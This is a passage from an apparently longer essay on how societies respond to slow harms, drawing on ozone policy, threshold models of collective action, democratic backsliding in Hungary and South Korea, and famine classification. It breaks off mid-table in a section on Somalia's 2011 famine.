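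Polio is a better test, because Americans mobilized against it without accusing anyone of negligence. It killed about 3,000 Americans in 1952, the year with the most recorded cases, while lung cancer killed several times as many. Millions of people gave small sums to the March of Dimes, the charity that paid for much of the vaccine research. Parents volunteered well over a million children for the vaccine trial in 1954, the same year the tobacco companies published their "Frank Statement".

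Iyengar's distinction between causing a problem and relieving it helps explain both cases. People can demand action from whoever can fix a harm, whether or not that party caused it. A harm can therefore become a political demand when it has either an attributable cause or an identifiable fixer.

Polio and lung cancer differed in other ways that probably mattered more than blame. Polio came in frightening summer epidemics and often paralysed children, while lung cancer mostly killed older adults one at a time. Cigarette makers also had billions of dollars in sales to protect and paid to keep the cause of lung cancer in dispute, whereas no industry stood to lose much if polio disappeared.

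## Available substitutes

People may be much slower to take up a problem when they see no way to solve it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this "no solution, no problem". In *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), he argued that a difficulty becomes a policy problem only once somebody can suggest what to do about it. By that standard, being unable to travel to Mars is just a longing. Donors did pay for polio vaccine research for years before a vaccine existed, but they had reason to believe that scientists could make one.

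The phrase is literally false, since Americans recognized AIDS as a serious problem long before doctors could treat it effectively. A more plausible claim is that people acknowledge a problem more readily when they can see an affordable solution. If the harm comes from something useful, that solution is usually an available substitute that provides the same benefits.

A substitute makes it easier to act, so it could make people who already believe in a problem more willing to do something about it. Few would dispute this, and the long dependence on Groningen's gas is an example of how much harder it is to act without a substitute. A substitute may also affect whether people believe in the problem at all, even though the difficulty of a remedy has no bearing on whether a danger is real. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares this to a patient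 who may be more likely to question a diagnosis if they face a year of gruelling treatment than if they only have to take a pill.

### Whether the remedy changes belief in the problem

Psychologists call the second effect "solution aversion". Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested for it in four studies. In the best-known one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market one, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today (2014), Duke University's news service, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

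Liberals reacted similarly. Supporters of gun control thought violent home break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was stricter ones.

If solution aversion is real, it is probably weaker than the first experiments suggested. Those experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the figures for Republicans come from a few dozen people in each group. The gap of 33 percentage points, about 0.8 standard deviations, is also suspiciously large. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations across 76 experiments, with about 76,000 participants in total, that tried to change Americans' attitudes to climate change. When researchers tried to replicate 274 positive findings from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, only 55% held up.

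Later work gives it some support. *Not My Pandemic* (2021), an experiment with 438 Americans, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers highlighted government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the researchers highlighted market-oriented solutions. Only the first result concerns belief in the problem, and the experiment tested the idea on a new subject rather than repeating the original test. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found in a survey that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. They point out that dislike of the policies could be reducing belief, but doubts about climate change could equally be reducing support.

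The experiments also provide little direct evidence about affordable substitutes, because Campbell and Kay varied whether a remedy suited people's politics, not how much it cost. Republicans may also see a text that recommends regulation as the work of political opponents, which would give them a reason to distrust its science whatever they thought of the remedy.

### Spray cans before the ozone hole

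Ozone depletion is the standard example of a slow, invisible threat that governments dealt with. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they were stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Because they are so stable, CFCs do not break down in the lower air. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules, because every reaction leaves it free to react again.

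*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the industry said the theory that CFCs destroy it was unproven. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. In 1978 the US federal government banned them in nearly all aerosols, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. The European Community cut their use in sprays by only 30%.

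Giving up these sprays was easy because pumps and roll-on deodorants were already on sale, and other propellants, such as butane, cost less than CFCs. People could not notice the harm, but they acted on a scientific prediction about an identifiable product they could do without.

Despite the bans, world production of CFCs had nearly returned to its 1974 level by the mid-1980s. CFCs had no equally cheap substitute in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and the cleaning of electronic parts, and demand for these uses kept growing.

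### The hole, the treaty and DuPont

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about a third lower than in earlier decades. NASA's satellite maps then showed that the loss, which no model had predicted, covered an area the size of a continent.

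Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to seem unlikely and the candidates looked too expensive to sell. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that September it supported international limits, though not yet a complete phase-out. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone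 was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The company may have accepted the science because it now had something else to sell, which would suggest that its solution aversion had worn off, or because the evidence had become much stronger in the same month. It is not possible to tell which from this episode.

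### Later tightening and the state of the ozone layer

The 1987 limits were too weak to restore the ozone layer. Governments agreed in London in 1990 that industrial countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010.

Some of the substitutes were also harmful. As the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains, manufacturers first turned to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Industrial countries have since phased out most uses of HCFCs, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs under the Kigali Amendment. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the World Meteorological Organization.

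The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 international assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

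### Why governments agreed

By Birkland's conditions, the ozone hole was a doubtful focusing event. It had been growing since the 1970s, scientists knew about it before the public did, and it had not visibly hurt anyone. The popular explanation for the Montreal Protocol is nevertheless that the hole shocked the world into acting. It had a memorable name and a frightening picture, and the treaty came little more than two years after its discovery.

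Participants and scholars disagree about whether the ozone hole influenced the 1987 negotiators. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody knew what had caused it, and relied instead on models of gradual global ozone loss. The dates support Benedick, since scientists announced the first strong evidence that chlorine was responsible on September 30, 1987, two weeks after the signing. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin replied that the hole made delegates more receptive to arguments for precaution, even though they had agreed not to base the treaty on it. Both could be right, because delegates can leave a subject off the agenda and still worry about it. It is easier to argue that the hole influenced the later tightening of the treaty, because by 1990 scientists had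 firmly linked it to CFCs.

Britain does not fit the popular explanation well. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was significantly more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting substances. Commercial interest explains this better. The British chemical company ICI was a major exporter of CFCs, and Britain had not banned them in sprays. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol market, and in 1984 an environmental group had sued the government to make it regulate the remaining uses. If new American rules were coming anyway, the companies were better off with a treaty that bound their foreign competitors too. In a 1997 article, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont also saw a chance to replace a cheap product with more profitable ones. But DuPont refused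 in March 1988 to end production, which suggests that profit from substitutes was not its only motive, or at least that it was not yet sure of the profit.

Sunstein puts more weight on the benefits to the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even if no other country took part, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it benefits of only $12 billion. The United States therefore had good reason to act on ozone whatever other countries did, which is unusual for a global problem.

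The agency published its figures after the signing, but the White House Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the administration's internal debate in 1987. Not everyone there was persuaded, and Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and suggests that considerations other than costs and benefits may also drive governments' climate decisions.

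Sunstein's account overlaps with the one based on substitutes, since the cost was low partly because companies expected to find replacements. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, attributes the favourable ratio of benefits to costs largely to available or likely substitutes. On the agency's own estimates, however, the Protocol could have cost over 60 times as much before acting alone stopped being worthwhile, so the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if substitutes had not been cheap. Substitutes probably mattered more to the politics, because companies would bear the costs at once while most of the benefits would go to people not yet born.

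The treaty's design best explains why it spread. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supplies and its customers. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Governments could speed up the agreed cuts without ratifying a new treaty each time, and expert panels, which included industry engineers, regularly advised them on what had become feasible. Eventually every country joined. But the design does not explain why the first governments wanted limits, and parts of it depended on substitutes. As Legal Planet notes, rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build up CFC industries because the cost was low compared with the benefit.

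### Whether the substitutes came first

The answer depends on how the chemicals are used. The Protocol also covers other chemicals that destroy ozone, including methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil.

| Use | Substitutes when governments first acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | On sale, and often cheaper | Consumers switched from 1974, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 |
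| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Known to chemists, but not in commercial production | Governments agreed to halve CFC use in 1987, and rich countries ended production by 1996 |
| Asthma inhalers | None approved for patients | Governments granted exemptions, and the commonest CFC inhaler stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2008 |
| Soil treatment with methyl bromide | Costlier or less effective, according to many growers | Rich countries agreed to stop by 2005, but Californian strawberry growers had exemptions until 2016 |

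Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were available before regulation, but those for refrigeration mostly came later. Companies had dropped their research on new refrigerants when the prospect of regulation faded, and they resumed it when regulation again seemed likely. The first large factories for these refrigerants opened only after the Montreal Protocol was in force. Electronics companies had regarded CFC solvents as almost irreplaceable, but within a few years of the signing many had switched to cleaning with water or changed their methods so that the parts needed no cleaning. When governments signed the protocol in 1987, they therefore had no available substitute for most uses, but they had good reason to expect one. They began by requiring a cut of half, which gave companies time to develop substitutes.

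If an expected substitute is enough for a society to act, and a decision to act can produce one, then the lack of a substitute today is weak evidence that the society cannot respond. Counting expected substitutes also makes it harder to test whether action depends on having a substitute, because after a success it is nearly always possible to find somebody who had expected one.

The differences between uses are better evidence than the treaty's overall success, because governments faced the same harm under the same agreement and moved fastest where the alternatives were cheapest. But the uses also differed in other ways. Inhalers keep people alive, which would have justified an exemption almost regardless of what substitutes cost, and strawberry growers had influential allies in Congress. The Protocol also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products.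 Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research on how rising emissions from this use, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The ozone case shows that governments can act on a slow threat before it visibly hurts anyone, and the prospect of a substitute probably made this easier. But the case doesn't establish that a substitute is either necessary or sufficient. It includes no governments that faced the same threat without a substitute in prospect. Ozone loss also had a clearly attributable cause, and for the United States the benefits of acting far exceeded the costs.

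## Thresholds for collective action and the loss of power in small steps

People may notice a harm, know who caused it and see a remedy, yet still wait because too few others are acting. There are two plausible accounts of the response threshold, the point at which people stop waiting and mobilize. In one, pressure builds on institutions that resist change until they yield. In the other, people join a movement once they see that enough others have joined. The second account also helps explain how a society can lose power in small steps when it would have defended that power against a sudden attack.

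### Friction in institutions

Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that leaders can attend to only a few issues, so they leave most to small groups of officials and lobbyists, who present their subject as too dull or technical for outsiders. Policy stays stable until critics find a new way to describe the issue and a new audience for it.

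Decision-making rules add more resistance to change. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) gives the example of Social Security, the federal pension programme, which covered only 6% of elderly Americans in 1940. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged Congress to expand it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. But between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor changes. In August 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and extended the programme to many more people.

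Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake. Friction holds the earth's plates in place while pressure builds, and then they slip all at once. In politics, the friction is the difficulty of getting enough people to agree. If a programme falls behind what people need by 1 unit a year, and its opponents can block any change until the gap reaches 10, the programme will stand still for nine years and jump by 10 in the tenth, even though the need grew steadily.

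To look for this pattern, the researchers calculated how much each category of the federal budget changed from year to year between 1947 and 2000. If Congress had responded in proportion to many independent pieces of information, the changes should have roughly followed a bell curve. Instead, most were tiny, a few were enormous, and there were fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would contain. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Raising distances to the fourth power gives extreme changes a great deal of weight. They expected higher kurtosis where it is harder to reach a decision, and the averages for their three groups fit:

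| What changes | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 |
| Election results, share prices and news coverage | 6.4 |
| Hearings, laws, executive orders and specialist coverage of Congress | 22.8 |
| Federal budgets | 72.4 |

The order is less consistent within the groups. House hearings scored 29.3 and laws 23.8, even though holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law. Jones and colleagues also warn that a few extreme values can distort kurtosis, and they left out changes of more than 1,000%. Still, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that in Belgium and Denmark, too, kurtosis was higher where decisions were harder to make.

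More seriously, nobody can measure all the information that reaches a government. Wars and recessions come suddenly, so budgets might jump even if institutions did not resist change. The method also ignores the order of the changes. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, became one of the largest items in the budget mostly through steady growth, which hardly shows up in a count of yearly jumps.

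If friction explains the pattern, a response may still come after a long period of inaction. But pressure builds only if somebody keeps track of the gap, and in the moving-baseline model people forget most of it. The friction theory also cannot predict when the jump will come, or whether it will come in time to prevent the damage.

### A crowd of 100 people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to strike, leave a dull lecture or join a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. It reflects both what the person wants and what they risk, so two people with the same threshold may hold different political views.

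In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters and there is only one. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one step in one person's threshold.

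More generally, if *r* is the share of people who have joined so far, the share in the next round is *F*(*r*), the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, at most about six people out of 100 join. Once their standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is 25 in both cases, so a poll that reported only average willingness to act would miss the difference.

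Inaction is therefore poor evidence that people don't care. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that 100 people who would each join after seeing a single participant will do nothing if nobody is willing to go first. They also found that the model is less fragile when simulated people occasionally act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. These deviations could carry a movement across a gap like the missing threshold of 1, or start one in a group with nobody willing to go first.

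Granovetter offered no empirical test, and his basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else. Real crowds are more scattered. The 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, for example, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards by choosing thresholds that fit.

### Why a public event helps people act together

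People in a square can count the rioters, but citizens considering a protest or a strike usually have to guess what others will do. Their guess depends on what they think others know. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on.

Suppose 100 workers would each strike if they expected at least 60 others to. A manager privately tells each worker that their pay will fall. All 100 are angry, but none knows whether the others have heard, so they may all stay at work. If the manager announces the same cut at a meeting, the workers learn nothing more about their pay, but each one sees the others hear the news. The political scientist Michael Chwe used this reasoning in *Rational Ritual* (2001) to explain why public ceremonies matter to rulers, since people at a ceremony can see that others are there too.

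There is experimental evidence that people reason roughly like this. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a safe payment and working with a partner for a larger one, paid only if the partner made the same choice. Participants chose joint work much more often when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to both partners than when each had heard about it privately.

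Governments that fear protest also seem to understand the danger of common knowledge. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) studied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites and found that censors left much harsh criticism of the government online. The censors focused on removing posts that might lead people to gather in the streets, including some that supported the government. Such posts could threaten order directly, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of common knowledge.

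This gives another reason for Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers discover a focusing event at nearly the same time. People who watch a disaster live know that millions of others are watching. In a slow decline, one person may notice the change this year and another in five years, and neither can tell how many others have noticed. Common knowledge can also discourage action, because everyone learns from a badly attended protest that few people were willing to come.

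### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

A constitution can't enforce itself. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that leaders respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, usually because they expect citizens to resist together if they don't. Defending rights is therefore a coordination problem.

In an invented example, a ruler tries to take 3 from each of two groups of citizens. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so, and resistance stops the ruler only if both groups join in. If both resist, each loses only 1. If neither does, each loses 3. A group that resists alone loses 4. Each group is therefore better off resisting only if it expects the other to resist too.

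The ruler can do better by taking 3 from the second group only and giving 1 of it to the first. The first group would then have to give up its share and bear the burden of resisting to protect the second. It has a selfish reason to do so only if it might be the next victim and expects the second group to defend it in return. Even then, the groups need to agree beforehand on which acts call for resistance, because they may otherwise disagree about whether an act is an outrage or ordinary politics.

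Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to weaken the Whigs, and most of the Tories, the other main party, went along with it. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading members of both parties helped to drive him out. The Declaration of Rights then listed specific things a monarch could not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Such limits help even if exactly where they are set is somewhat arbitrary, because each citizen can predict what the others will regard as a violation. PolicyEd makes the same point about the American Constitution and Bill of Rights, arguing that a successful democracy needs clear limits and citizens who will unite against anyone who violates them.

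### How small steps avoid the line

A leader who wants more power can avoid provoking joint resistance by never doing anything that everyone regards as a violation. Suppose 100 people will each protest if a measure hits them directly or if they can see at least 15 others protesting. If one decree hits all 100, they all protest at once. If ten successive measures each hit a different ten people, each measure draws only ten protesters, too few for anyone else to join, although by the end everyone has suffered the same harm.

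This result depends on each group going home before the next measure arrives. If the first ten people were still protesting when the second measure came, there would be 20 protesters and everyone else would join. Organizations that keep old grievances alive, such as parties, unions and newspapers, can therefore make small steps much riskier for a leader, who has an obvious reason to target them.

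The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi is usually credited with the phrase "salami tactics" for the way his party removed its rivals slice by slice after the Second World War. Signé uses the same phrase for an everyday method of passing reforms, in which decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see how far the whole reform will go. So small steps are not in themselves a sign of bad intentions, which is one reason opponents find it hard to agree on when to resist.

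Democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually remove the constraints on their own power, is the closest well-studied case of a population losing collective power by degrees. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) examines 16 cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. It attributes backsliding to polarization, the leader's control of the legislature, and incremental abuses that divide and disorient the opposition.

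### Voters who see the steps and accept them

Small steps may also succeed with voters who understand exactly what is happening. In the model in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023), voters care only about policy, and they value democracy because it lets them replace bad leaders with better ones. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains how the model works.

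In a simple model, political views lie along a line, with voters at 0 and the incumbent somewhere between 0 and 1. At each election the challenger either agrees with the voters or is an extremist at −1. The voters' loss is the square of their distance from whoever governs. If the incumbent is at 0.3, they lose 0.09 under the incumbent and 1 under an extremist.

Before each election, the incumbent can tilt the rules to raise their chance of staying in office if voters reject them. This chance starts at zero and never falls. At 90%, voters would have to reject the incumbent ten times on average to remove them. When the challenger is an extremist, voters must therefore choose between a worse government now and less ability to change governments later.

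Democracy can break down in two ways. Under what Luo and Przeworski call "populism", voters find the incumbent much more appealing than the likely alternatives, so they knowingly accept losing a power they don't expect to use. Under "polarization", voters will oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, so the incumbent can hope to survive only by tilting the rules. Democracy is safe when the alternatives are neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Even then, citizens must let popular incumbents gain some security in office.

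If citizens fail to coordinate, as in Weingast's account, a clearer limit on what leaders may do should help them. A clearer limit will achieve little if citizens already see the leader violate it and prefer that leader anyway.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) tested how much voters would give up for democracy. About 1,700 Americans chose between pairs of invented candidates for their state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background. Some also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that backed the other party or having the governor ignore rulings by judges from that party.

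Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. In pairings that resembled real elections, with typical combinations of party and policy, they lost only 3.5%. About 13% of participants were willing to vote for the other party's candidate when their own party's candidate took such a position. A party gains from closing polling stations if the benefit to it outweighs the votes it loses by doing so.

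A loss of 3.5% could still decide a close race. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the participants read a plain description of what each candidate proposed. In a real campaign, the candidate's party would deny that the proposal was undemocratic, so the penalty might be even smaller. On the other hand, the opposition could campaign on the issue for months.

Svolik also built a model of these trade-offs, which Grillo and colleagues describe. In it, voters who value democracy dislike electoral manipulation in proportion to the square of its size. The model covers only a single decision. If it were extended to a series, and voters judged each manipulation separately, a leader would lose 1 unit of goodwill for one manipulation of size 1, but only 0.1 in total for ten of size 0.1 (0.01 each). This suggests that leaders could lose less support by taking small steps, even when voters notice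 every one.

### One night in Seoul

Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, and placed the media under military control. Soldiers landed near the Assembly by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Thousands of people gathered outside, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live while climbing over the fence.

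At about 1 a.m., 190 of the Assembly's 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. None voted against. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after the declaration. The Assembly impeached him on December 14, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

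Almost all the conditions that favour resistance in theories of coordination were present that night. The whole country learned of the declaration at the same time, from the president himself. Many older Koreans remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju, so few people needed to be told what it meant. The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Members therefore knew that Yoon had crossed a line and what to do next.

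Agreement weakened once the immediate danger had passed. A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7 because nearly all of his party's members stayed away from the vote. Lee won the presidential election of June 2025, but the candidate from Yoon's party still received 41% of the vote.

### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. It used this majority to make many separate changes over the following decade, including these:

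| Year | Change | Who felt it first |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A new media regulator, with members chosen by Fidesz | Journalists and broadcasters |
| 2011 | A lower retirement age for judges, down from 70 to 62 | More than 200 older judges |
| 2011 | New electoral districts and a formula that gave winning parties extra seats | Opposition parties |
| 2017 | A law that led Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna | Students and academics |
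| 2018 | A foundation close to the government took over more than 400 media outlets | Readers of local newspapers, among others |

Each change had some ordinary justification, and many resembled rules in other democracies. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes the method as "small bites, each one providing the basis for the next." The new electoral rules, for instance, helped Fidesz turn 45% of the vote into another two-thirds majority in 2014.

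Remedies tended to come late and address one step at a time. In November 2012 the European Union's highest court ruled that Hungary's new retirement age for judges was age discrimination. By then the government had replaced many of the senior judges, and those who returned did not always get their old positions back.

Tens of thousands of Hungarians protested against the new constitution in January 2012, but the government kept it. In October 2014 the government proposed an internet tax of 150 forints (about 60 American cents) per gigabyte. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest, and Orbán dropped the plan within two weeks. The tax would have affected nearly everyone at once, including Fidesz voters, while the loss of an independent court or regulator affects few people directly. The tax was also much easier for the government to give up than control of the courts, so its retreat doesn't show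 that protest could have saved the courts' independence.

The contrast between South Korea and Hungary fits the argument about small steps, but the two countries differed in more than speed. Yoon was very unpopular, and his opponents controlled the Assembly. Orbán had a two-thirds majority and won four elections in a row, taking 54% of the vote in 2022. The electoral conditions were unfair, but many voters evidently preferred him to a divided opposition, much as they do in the "populism" version of Luo and Przeworski's model. A popular leader with Orbán's majority might have got away with faster changes, and Yoon would probably have struggled to pass even small ones.

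### The 2026 election

Orbán lost the election on April 12, 2026, after 16 years in power. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won a little over half of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats. Turnout was nearly 80%, and Orbán conceded the same evening. Magyar became prime minister in May.

A scandal had set this in motion in February 2024, when a news site revealed that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned within days. Magyar, until then a little-known Fidesz insider, publicly broke with the party and attracted large crowds. Unlike, say, a change in how parliament picked constitutional judges, the pardon was easy to understand, could be traced to a specific person and contradicted the government's claim to protect children.

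In June 2024 Tisza won about 30% of the vote in the European Parliament election. Opponents of Fidesz had divided their votes among several parties, and now they could all see which one had a chance. A threshold model would explain the speed of Tisza's rise in roughly this way. Luo and Przeworski's model fits too, because Magyar was a conservative whom many former Fidesz voters could accept, so they no longer had to choose between a government they liked and the ability to remove it. But high inflation, a weak economy and anger about corruption also hurt Orbán, and we can't tell from one election how many people voted to restore democracy.

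The result counts against the idea that power lost in small steps is gone for good. In 2022 the European Parliament had called Hungary an "electoral autocracy", and Political Violence at a Glance had said earlier that the country had "probably crossed the line into authoritarianism". Yet elections remained competitive enough for the government to lose, and the electoral formula that had magnified Orbán's victories also magnified Magyar's. The new government held two-thirds of the seats, the share needed to amend the constitution.

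The reversal still took 16 years, and it depended on an honest count and a leader who accepted the result. Venezuela's July 2024 election had neither. The opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that it had won by about two to one, but the authorities declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner and he began another term. Venezuelan voters had reached their threshold but could no longer remove him through an election.

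Democratic erosion can also make a government slower to notice other problems. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) found that Brazil's budget moved in somewhat less extreme jumps after the country became a democracy, and they suggest that democratic governments take in information better. If losing democracy has the opposite effect, a country that loses it gradually may also respond later to its other slow threats. Whether people can recover lost influence late, as Hungarians did, depends on whether they still control some means of taking it back. This is also a central question about gradual disempowerment by AI.

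## Official declarations in place of a triggering event

A slow harm may never produce a moment as clear as the declaration of martial law in Seoul, but a society could try to create its own trigger. It would choose a measure, set a threshold in advance and agree on what happens when the measure crosses it. The announcement would turn a gradual change into a yes or a no, like the graph of the frozen lake, and everyone would hear it on the same day. Hunger monitors have built most of such a system for famine.

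### How analysts classify famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a scale for the severity of food shortages. UN food monitors devised it in Somalia in 2004, and governments, UN agencies and charities now use it together in more than 30 countries. Analysts give each area the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached, and check the result against rates of malnutrition and death:

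| Phase | Typical household | Acutely malnourished children | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can meet its needs | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | Can afford food but not all other essentials | 5–10% | Under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | Skips meals, or sells animals and tools to eat | 10–15% | 0.5–1 |
| 4. Emergency | Has large gaps in its food | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5. Famine | Has almost no food and no way left to get it | 30% or more | 2 or more |

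An area is in famine only if it meets three tests. At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a district of 100,000 people, the death-rate test means 20 deaths a day, which would kill about 7% of the population in a year. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that a single household can be in Phase 5 without the area being in famine. Even 19,000 starving people in that district would not be enough to meet the first test.

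Working groups in each country do the routine analysis. National governments often lead these groups, and *Five levels of famine prevention* says this is sometimes a problem because governments have a stake in the result. When the evidence points to famine, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts has to check that evidence. The committee can also find that famine is "likely" if two of the three tests are met and data for the third are missing, or project a famine three or four months ahead.

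International law does not require anyone to respond to an official declaration, according to the Wikipedia article *2011 East Africa drought*.

### Somalia, 2010–2012

The UN first used the scale to declare a famine in Somalia in 2011. Two monitoring services had seen the famine coming: a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States government funds. Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, list their warnings, including these:

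| Date | Warning or declaration |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern, could bring a poor harvest and poor pasture |
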